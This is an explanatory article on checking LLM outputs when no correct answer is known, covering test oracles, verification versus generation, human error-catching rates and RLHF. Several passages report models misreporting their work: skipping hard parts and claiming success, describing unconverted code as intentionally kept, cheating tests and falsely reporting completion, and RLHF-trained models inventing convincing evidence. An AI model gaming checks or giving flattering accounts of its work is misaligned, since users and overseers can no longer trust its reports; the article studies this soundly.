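# How to tell valid from erroneous LLM outputs when you do not know what a correct answer looks like

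## What checking means when there is no answer key

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and produces new text in reply to a request. That text may be a letter, computer code, a statistical analysis or a mathematical proof. Many people now ask LLMs for things they could not have made themselves, and then have to decide whether to use the result. Checking, or verifying, an output means finding out whether it is correct. This is much harder when nobody has the right answer to compare it with, and when the user may not even know what a right answer would look like.

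Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from software testing. A *reference solution* is an answer already established as correct, such as those at the back of a school arithmetic book. An *oracle* is any procedure that determines whether an output is correct for a given input. It need not contain the answer. Someone with a bunch of unlabelled keys doesn't know what the right one looks like, but can find it by trying each key in the lock. A *partial oracle* can expose some wrong outputs but cannot confirm a right one. For example, a restaurant bill is wrong if the total is lower than the price of the main course, but a higher total may also be wrong.

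A *specification* states what a correct output must do or satisfy, such as a carpenter's order for a shelf that fits an 80-centimetre alcove and bears 40 kilograms. A *subtle error* is one that causes no crash or warning and leaves the result looking plausible. For example, someone who copies a Sunday train time from the weekday timetable has a believable departure time and discovers the mistake on the platform. A *false acceptance* occurs when a wrong output passes a check, and a *false rejection* occurs when a correct output fails one.

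### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on sample inputs and checking the outputs. Computers are good at generating the inputs, but deciding whether each output is right is hard to automate. Testers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a 1981 text reproduced on the software testing website DevelopSense, Howden treated an oracle as necessary for testing and described it as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". It could be a table, a set of hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of the requirements.

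Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs whose output testers cannot compare with a known correct answer. Some programs exist, in her words, "in order to determine the answer in the first place". An engineer who writes a simulation to learn how a new bridge will sway, for example, has no table of correct results to check it against. But Weyuker observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The cosine of an angle always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 is faulty. Someone who asks an LLM for an analysis they cannot do themselves is in much the same position as Weyuker's tester.

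Barr and colleagues describe a ground truth oracle, G, which always gives the right verdict but is available only in the most trivial cases. A real oracle, D, is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning it never accepts anything incorrect. It is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it never rejects anything correct. In general, an oracle cannot be both. The diner's check on the bill is complete but not sound, since it never rejects a correct bill but accepts many wrong ones. A diner who paid only bills of under three items, each added up twice by hand, would come close to soundness but reject most correct bills.

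The survey also allows for oracles that return a probability rather than a verdict. Such an oracle must be right more often than a coin flip by some real margin, so that repeated runs can bring the user as close to certainty as they like. The definition requires this margin on every output, not just on average. A checker that is right 80% of the time overall may be wrong nearly every time on one kind of output, and running it again will not help there.

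Most research on test oracles, which are ways of deciding whether a program's output is correct, covers cases where something already exists to check against. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles built from a formal specification, and 245 concerned oracles derived from something else, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program or a relation that must hold between its outputs. Another 76 dealt with faults that are obvious in nearly any program, such as a crash. Only 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person must judge the output.

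Human oracles are expensive and not especially reliable. The survey describes a study by Staats and co-workers of Daikon, a tool that infers rules a program seems always to obey from records of its runs. Some of those rules are false, and people have to identify them. In the study, people misclassified half of the false rules. Presentation also affects how well people judge. In work by Afshan and co-workers, people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the text in them was readable rather than a random string of characters.

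Some testers think Howden's definition overstates what an oracle can do. Michael Bolton, in the 2015 DevelopSense post *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness*, argued that an oracle can only help someone recognise a problem. The oracle may itself be wrong, because a reference document can go out of date, an expert can forget something, and a checking program can have its own bugs. And however many times a calculator returns 4 for 2 + 2, a tester who concludes that it always will is generalising from past cases. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, on Cem Kaner's website, similarly treats oracles as useful rules of thumb that sometimes point to the wrong decision. This goes a little far as a general claim, since anyone can confirm completely whether a filled-in sudoku obeys the rules. But it fairly describes nearly everything people do to check large software.

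### What the user has instead of an answer

How much a missing answer key matters depends on what the user has instead. People in four quite different positions all describe an output as "hard to check".

Some users would recognise a correct answer when they saw it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out that if an LLM supplies a web address, the user can click on it to see whether the page exists, though checking that the page supports what the LLM said about it takes some reading. Even when each answer is easy to check, checking all of them can take too much work. The same essay gives the example of an LLM that must extract one number from a table in each of a million PDF files. Anybody can check a single answer by opening the file and finding the table, but checking every answer this way would mean doing the whole task by hand. Sampling helps, but a user who checks 300 random answers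 and finds no mistakes can only be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which still allows for nearly ten thousand wrong numbers.

Users of code and data analysis more often know only some properties of a correct answer. One reader of Bolton's post on DevelopSense described testing a tool that performed complicated rule-based calculations. While waiting for an expert to supply the expected results, the tester found two definite faults: a value went up where it should have gone down, and some totals left out inputs that belonged in them. The programmers fixed both before the expert delivered any of the results. Without knowing the right numbers, though, the tester could not have confirmed that the repaired tool was correct.

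Other answers can be judged only by their consequences. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on AI researcher Jason Wei's website, gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. Similarly, we have to wait to see whether a forecast comes true, or whether code that looked fine breaks once customers depend on it. Those waits end, but the wait to judge a research idea may not end soon enough to be useful. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument among researchers that even peer review is often not enough to know how much an idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only with time.

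Some users have not decided what they want. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about measuring what AI systems can do, calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been achieved. The two cases need different remedies. No test can establish that a summary covers "the important points" until the reader has decided which points those are.

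A single request can put the same person in all four positions. Suppose a shop owner asks an LLM for a program that forecasts next month's sales. The owner can see at once whether the program opens the sales file. They know that the daily figures must add up to the monthly one and that no forecast should be negative. They will find out next month whether the forecast was any good. And they may never have thought about whether returned goods count as sales, in which case the program already handles returns in a way the owner did not choose.

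### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the optimism about LLM outputs rests on the idea that checking an output takes less effort than producing it. If that is true, users can safely delegate work they could not do themselves. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, writes in its textbook that methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for experts to evaluate are also viable only if verification is easier than generation.

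*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The essay also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but someone who first assembles a thorough set of tests can then check any number of proposed programs quickly.

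The sudoku example is sound, but the website example is weaker. A layperson can confirm that photographs upload and appear, but not that the site stores passwords safely or would keep working with a million simultaneous visitors. The layperson therefore has only a partial oracle, which the essay treats as a full one.

Wei's essay also concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, which it calls verifier's law. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a checker approves its output, so it works best where people agree on what is good and where checks are fast, can run on many outputs at once, track quality closely and can rank better answers above worse ones. If this is right, the outputs that users find hardest to check will tend to be the ones on which training gave the model the weakest guidance.

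Sceptics of the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one trace the intuition to computer science. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, so finding a solution can be far harder than checking one. But NP by definition contains only problems with quickly checkable solutions, so this belief supports the general claim only where checking is easy.

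Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than finding one, and the sceptics' standard example is the halting program. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, since one that prints a single word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a method existed, one could write a program that applies it to its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the result is "halts" and stopping if the result is "does not halt", so either result would be wrong.

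This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the producer has to write only one program, of their own choosing, while the checker has to handle every possible program. The one-word program contains no loops, so anyone can see that it halts without a universal method. Multiplying primes is a fairer example. Anyone with a computer can pick two large primes and multiply them. Confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard, because no publicly known method for an ordinary computer factors large numbers quickly. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. Extra output of this kind is called a certificate, and an answer can be much easier to check when it comes with one.

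Signatures can be harder or easier to check than to produce, depending on the kind. In a talk, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*) granted that people can scrawl their own signature much more easily than anyone can tell whether a scribble is genuine. An audience member replied that the reverse is true of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without the secret key but which anyone can verify. Cryptographers designed them that way. Leike thinks the question worth asking is whether checking is easier for the tasks people care about, and he claims that it is for academic research.

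That claim is plausible if checking means confirming a flaw that somebody has already found, but much less plausible if it means confirming that a paper has no flaws. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. In security, an engineer can usually confirm a reported hole in a program, if need be by carrying out the attack, but to show that there is no hole, the engineer has to rule out every possible attack. An LLM that keeps reporting real faults for the user to repair is useful, but if it eventually reports none, that is weaker evidence that no faults remain than its earlier reports were that faults existed.

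People disagree about whether flaws are easy to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. Optimists cite the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and observe that laypeople tend to see the trick soon after someone explains it. Sceptics answer that flaws nobody can recognise would not appear in any list of examples. The optimists have the stronger case, at least for software, where a successful attack shows that a flaw is real whether or not anyone followed the reasoning, but most fields have no equivalent test. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about a long-running disagreement on this subject, found it funny that so many smart people cannot agree on whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

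### Refusing whatever is hard to check

A practical reply to the halting example is that nobody has to accept a puzzling program. A user who wants a program that halts, and receives one whose halting depends on a deep fact about arithmetic, can ask for a plainer one. Someone who wants a pile of sand over six inches tall, and gets one too close to six inches to judge, can ask for more sand. On this view, it doesn't matter that some correct answers are impossible to check, as long as others are easy to check and the user insists on those.

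Restricting the form of an output can make it easier to check. For example, it is hard to tell whether arbitrary HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so many websites accept comments only in a more limited notation such as Markdown, where harmful content is easier to exclude. A user can similarly ask an LLM for short functions instead of one long one, a standard method instead of an ingenious one, and the source page for every figure.

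The policy works if the task has correct answers that are easy to check, if the model can find them, and if the user can tell a plain answer from one that merely looks plain. The last condition is the most likely to fail. Subtle errors occur in answers that look fine, so a user who sends back only the answers that seem unclear will miss them. Anyone trying to deceive the user will also try to make wrong answers look plain.

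Sending answers back also gives wrong ones more chances to get through. Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time, and a strict user accepts half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance of producing a right answer that the user accepts, and a 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% chance of producing a wrong one that the user accepts. If the attempts are independent and the user stops at the first answer that passes, they need between five and six attempts on average, and about 19% of the answers they accept are wrong. On a harder task, where the model is right only 5% of the time, a user with the same acceptance rates needs about 14 attempts, and roughly 66% of the answers they accept are wrong.

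Rejecting answers that are hard to check also means rejecting some correct ones. The user may end up with a plain program that is slower than an ingenious one, or a standard method that misses what a better one would have found. This is often a good trade, but it isn't available when every correct answer is hard to check, as is likely for a large system that has to be secure or a research idea whose worth will show only in ten years. The user must then either go without an answer or relax the rule and rely on partial checks.

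## Why an answer that looks right is weak evidence

People first check an output by reading it for anything that looks wrong, which catches some errors but not all. How far a user can trust an answer that passes depends on how often the reader passes wrong answers and how many of the answers were wrong to begin with.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these two quantities. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that the reader passes, and b the share of wrong outputs that the reader passes. The probability that a passed output is correct is then

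pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a model's outputs are correct, and that a careful reader passes 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reader passes 570 of the 600 correct ones and 240 of the 400 wrong ones. The probability that a passed output is correct is 570/810, or about 70%, only ten points higher than if nobody had read the outputs. A second reader with an answer key passes the same number of correct outputs but only 5% of the wrong ones, or 20, which raises the probability to about 97%.

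On a harder task, where only 10% of outputs are correct, the same two readers do much worse:

| Share of outputs that are correct | Probability correct after a pass, no answer key | Probability correct after a pass, with answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.68 |

The readers differ only in how they treat wrong outputs. Getting better at following correct outputs would barely help here, since the 0.70 would rise only to 0.71 even if the first reader never rejected a correct output.

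Rejections are more informative than acceptances. On the easier task, the reader without a key rejects 160 wrong outputs and 30 correct ones, so 84% of the rejected outputs are wrong. Someone can therefore have a long record of catching a model's real mistakes and still have little reason to trust the answers they accept.

Users seldom know p, and they seem to revise their guesses about it too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45, 35 and 25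 cents. The participants' bids also fell as failures increased, but by less than a third as much. Participants wrote their own instructions to the tool, so they may have had reasons to expect a different rate. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than failures on complicated ones.

### How many errors people catch

In experiments, people have done about as badly as the imaginary reader who passes 60% of wrong outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three LLM agents rate videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors among the system's ratings and asked human experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 60% of outputs are correct, putting these rates in the formula gives a probability of 0.71 that a passed output is correct, almost the same as for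 the imaginary reader. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where a system reports something that isn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it fails to report something that is.

The experts had also rated the videos themselves and could change their ratings after seeing the system's. They changed 17% of their ratings when the system was correct and 21% when it was wrong, so its correctness made little difference to how often they changed them.

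*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge model outputs under time limits. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They also saw a model's choice and its argument for it. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The study mainly examined the effect of a kind of training. With models that had not yet had that training, the readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers in one comparison and 47% in another, and the students accepted 30% of the wrong programs.

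The passages would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so three minutes is too short for a careful reading. The students' figure may be lower partly because they could run what they were judging, though the people and the tasks were also different.

These studies don show how much expertise helps. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared evaluators of different ability. The EduPanel experts missed a larger share of errors than the Python students did, but the two results aren't directly comparable because judging a lesson is a different job from judging a program. A direct test would give experts and novices the same outputs, with errors already known to the researchers.

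### Why wrong answers get through

People who write clumsily and misuse terms are often confused about their subject, so readers reasonably treat polish as a sign of competence. This doesn't work with an LLM, which has learned the style of good explanations and produces it whether or not the content is right. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

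Many users nevertheless judge by impression. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in an LLM's output. Only 46% of the usable comments mentioned any kind of verification. The rest described signs such as an illogical answer, too much detail, a vague explanation or a lack of sources. These signs can expose a bad answer, but a subtle error, by definition, shows none of them. Of the comments that mentioned verification, 30% described going back to the same model, for instance to ask how confident it was. The survey recorded what students said they do and did not test how well their methods work.

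Other readers check only the easy parts. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a customer whose AI agent spent five minutes documenting one module of an old business program and produced over 2,500 words. The customer's staff scanned the first 10 to 20 lines, saw that the description of the record layout was right, and concluded that the rest probably was too. That inference is weak because the parts that are easy to verify are usually also easy for the model to get right.

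Checking only the easy statements can make a document look more reliable than it is. Suppose a document makes 100 statements. Twenty are easy to check and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The other 80 are hard to check and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the document contains about 16 errors. A reader who checks all 20 easy statements has an 82% chance of finding no errors. A reader who checks 20 statements chosen at random has about a 3% chance of finding none, provided they can judge the hard ones. The Microsoft post recommends giving an expert a list of the business rules that the agent extracted and asking them to confirm or correct each one, which at least stops the expert from skipping the difficult ones.

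Many people read only the model's summary of its work, not the work itself. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes outputs that repeatedly turned out to be worse than they had seemed. He found that models skipped parts of large tasks, especially difficult parts whose completion was hard to see, and then reported success. Their reports often contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned omissions faintly or not at all.

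In one of his examples, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different method of running several operations at once, so that it could also be interrupted midway. The model added new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones, and the model never added the ability to interrupt it. The existing tests passed because they were still testing the old code. In its summary, the model described the old functions as deliberately kept for backward compatibility. The summary and the passing tests would both have given a reader reason to accept the work, but neither was evidence that the program had been converted.

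Greenblatt also found that asking a model directly about problems often revealed them. One model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the model displayed a neat sample without comment, but it immediately identified the flaw when he asked whether it noticed any issues. Asking "did you complete the full instructions?" also tended to get a model to report that it had not. Asking takes very little effort, though a model can only report the flaws it can detect.

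His account is one person's experience, without systematic counts, and he often could not tell whether a model lacked ability or tended to oversell its work. It mostly concerns Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. He often gave them very hard tasks and left them to run unsupervised, and he expected people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. He gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work where experts disagree and where checking is not much easier than doing.

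A model's stated confidence is only a modest help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected answers to 1,886 questions from GPT-5-mini and from more than 420 people. The model's confidence was similarly distributed across its right and wrong answers. Low confidence was still some warning of error, as the model got 38% right on a subset where its confidence was lowest, against 69% overall. But a user who accepted the confident answers would still have accepted many wrong ones.

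### What training on approval leaves behind

Developers often train LLMs partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the LLM to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. People can only mark down the errors they notice, so there is reason to expect the remaining errors to be the ones they miss.

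Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 1,000 of 2,000 answers wrong. Half of the wrong answers contain glaring errors, which reviewers pass 10% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which they pass 90% of the time. Overall, reviewers pass half of the wrong answers. If training then fixes exactly the errors that reviewers catch, 50 glaring errors and 450 subtle ones remain. When reviewers check the model's answers again, they pass 82% of the wrong ones. Suppose they also pass 95% of correct answers. Before training, a pass raised the probability that an answer was correct from 50% to 66%. After training, a pass raises it only from 75% to 78%, so reading the answers has become nearly useless as a check, even though the model is much more accurate.

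In this example the user is still better off. It would be worse if training taught the model to turn glaring errors into subtle ones. Wen and colleagues reported this in 2024, after using RLHF on two small models, one for questions about passages and one for programming. Evaluators' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading experiment, and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For wrong programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to laziness.

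The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The programmers who evaluated the code tended to write a few simple tests, and the researchers had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. One of its wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests it had become good at passing.

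This study is often cited for the idea that RLHF teaches models to mislead, but its training set-up had serious problems. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found them while trying to build on its code. They described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper. The software cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the passages, so training could only reward answers for sounding right.

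Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and changed the prompting. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They did this for only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming experiment, they found that the software had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. But in a longer version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the same post, the original team argued that many companies also have to shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitated reviewers with no time to consult it.

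The critics are right that the reading experiment does not show what ordinary RLHF does. It is better evidence of what can happen when whoever scores the answers cannot tell right from wrong, which is the situation in many tasks that are hard to check. Even then, scores do not always rise while accuracy falls. When the critics put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, it learned little but did not show this pattern. Wen and colleagues had also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The two teams' results are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests, since training helps when the score depends on correctness but is risky when it depends only on appearance.

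In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues extend the argument to a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making more powerful AI systems safe. They argue that the agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory experiment implies about how a system will behave in use. They contrast these with tasks such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct.

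Bowkis and colleagues expect errors on such tasks to be harder to find in AI-generated research than in human research. One reason is that training on approval selects for errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent testing a model for deception might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to examine, some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow, and agents with shared training may make the same mistakes.

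The paper argues its case without measuring how visible AI and human errors are. The evidence it cites on current models shows only that errors are common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, so the comparison depends on the paper's claim that AI systems are under more pressure to win approval. That is plausible for a model whose training directly rewards approval, but nobody has shown how large the difference is.

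They also point out that in most fields later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But a mistake in a safety assessment could come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Most LLM users have a better chance to correct mistakes, though a shop that relies on a faulty sales forecast may buy the stock before it discovers the error.

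### Help that has improved people's judgement

Training can also make answers easier to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Kirchner and co-workers in which one model learned to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, another learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a third learned to tell them apart. The explanations became easier to follow than those from a model trained only for correctness, though accuracy was modestly lower. Training on human judgement therefore need not favour hidden errors if developers also reward answers that a weaker checker can verify.

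People also judge better with some kinds of help. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's criticisms next to a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. In other experiments, judges who heard two models argue opposite sides did better than judges who heard only one model, which might be defending the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that most of these tasks were fairly simple. Most of the studies also recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether a judge who rejected a wrong solution had found the error.

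In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model's help made people more accurate mostly because they adopted its good suggestions. The experiment used 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Someone deciding whether to accept an output needs to catch bad suggestions, and there is much weaker evidence that this kind of help lets them do that.

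Breaking questions into parts worked well on some tasks. The model divided each question into smaller ones, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. This added 25 points on questions about long passages, though the set contained only about 30 questions, taken from the same collection that Wen and colleagues had used. It added nothing on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect the model divided those questions by the topic of the conversation, so none of the parts dealt with the deception.

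## Writing down what any correct answer must satisfy

A coffee subscription shop starts the month with 100 customers. During the month 20 people join and 6 leave, including one of the new customers. The owner asks an LLM for a script that reports what share of its customers the shop lost. The script could divide all six leavers by the 100 starting customers (6%), count only the five leavers who were there at the start (5%), or divide all six by the average of the starting and closing numbers, 100 and 114 (5.6%). Each version is correct under its own definition, so the owner can't call any of them wrong before choosing one.

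*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a shorter example of an ambiguous request. Removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An LLM will typically write code that keeps one copy. If the user wanted every repeated number dropped entirely, the code will run without errors but return the wrong list.

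### Settling on a definition

A user who has not decided what they want can do so in five steps. They list their requirements before reading the output, solve two or three tiny cases by hand, ask for several candidate answers, find an input on which the candidates differ, and then choose the result they want and record it as a test.

The list comes before the answer because a finished answer is persuasive. Someone who has just read a script that divides the number of customers who left by the number at the start will probably assume that is how customer loss is defined. Before seeing any script, the coffee seller might write that the loss should be 0% when nobody leaves, 100% when everybody leaves, and never above 100%.

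People tend to leave things off such lists. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps in programming requests into ten types, and its table is a useful set of reminders. The types are undefined terms, unspecified behaviour, unusual cases, the limits of ranges, the order of events, the format of the output, rules for comparing items and breaking ties, units, what belongs in a collection, and rounding. Several of these matter to the coffee seller, who needs to decide whether a customer who pauses a subscription has left, whether someone who cancels on the last day counts in this month or the next, and what the script should return for the month the shop opened, when it had no customers at the start.

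Tiny cases show whether the requirements and the possible definitions fit together. With ten customers, anyone can work out the answers on paper:

| Month | All leavers ÷ starting number | Starting customers who left ÷ starting number | All leavers ÷ average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 start, none join, 1 leaves | 10% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10 start, 5 join, 1 newcomer leaves | 10% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 10 start, none join, all 10 leave | 100% | 100% | 200% |
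| 10 start, 20 join, 15 leave (5 of them newcomers) | 150% | 100% | 120% |

Dividing by the average gives 200% when all 10 customers leave, since the average of 10 and 0 is 5. Dividing all leavers by the starting number can also go above 100% if many newcomers leave within the month. Only the definition that ignores newcomers meets all three of the owner's requirements, but it gives a loss of 0% in the month when the only person to leave was a newcomer. An owner who worries about people quitting after their first bag of coffee may decide to drop the 100% limit or report two figures.

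The owner could draw up that table only if they already knew the three definitions. Someone who doesn't know them can ask the model for several scripts, each in a fresh conversation, and run them all on the same months. If nobody joins in a month, the scripts that divide by the starting number always agree, whichever leavers they count, so the owner needs a month in which a newcomer leaves. They can find one easily by running the scripts on a year of real records and looking at any month where the results differ. An owner who settles on starting customers then records the month from the opening example as a test, with 5% as the expected result, so that anyone who later changes the script can run the test again.

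Comparing candidates can't reveal a choice they all make the same way. If every script counts a customer who cancels on Monday and returns on Tuesday as lost, the scripts will agree every month, and only the owner's list or a hand-worked case will reveal the choice.

### Requirements that change as people read

A list of criteria written in advance may change once you start judging outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners decide how to judge an LLM that had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and then looks for automatic checks that agree with those marks. Five of the nine added or reinterpreted criteria while marking, which the researchers call criteria drift.

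Some changes came from seeing unexpected outputs. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The instructions told the model not to extract hashtags, but it sometimes gave "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". Two other participants disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the # character and so suited only the one who accepted "Nike".

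Other changes loosened the requirements to match what the model produced. Two participants at first rejected any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. Relaxing a requirement because the model keeps breaking it is riskier than adding one after seeing a new kind of failure, since the user may end up describing what the model does instead of what they need. It helps to keep a dated copy of the original list and to ask whether each relaxation would have seemed acceptable before there were any outputs. The user should also recheck outputs they have already judged, as several participants realised they needed to.

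Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. Their study had nine people work for up to 40 minutes, mostly on a task somebody else had set, which is thin evidence for such a general claim. The coffee seller, for example, can define customer loss without reading any scripts. The claim is more plausible for judgements of writing or relevance. The two participants who marked outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and one who hadn't done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. For judgements of this kind, a user could write a rough list of criteria, read a batch of outputs they don't intend to use, revise the list, and only then judge the outputs that matter.

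### Choosing between concrete results

People often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state a rule. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which relies on this. An LLM writes candidate programs and tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program, shows the user one test, and asks whether the proposed output is right. It then drops the programs that conflict with the user's answer and repeats with another test.

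In the version that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe, the system picks the test that splits the remaining programs most evenly. If m programs pass a test and n fail it, the test's score is

min(m, n) / max(m, n)

For example, the coffee seller might have eight scripts. Four return 6% for the opening month, three return 5% and one returns 5.6%. A test that proposes 6% splits them four against four and scores 1, while one that proposes 5.6% splits them one against seven and scores 0.14. The first test removes four scripts whatever the owner answers, but the second will probably remove only one.

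Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers. For each of three small problems, the programmers had to pick the correct program from five candidates or report that none was correct. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. When they judged two proposed tests before answering, they were right 84% of the time and reported much less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40% statistically.

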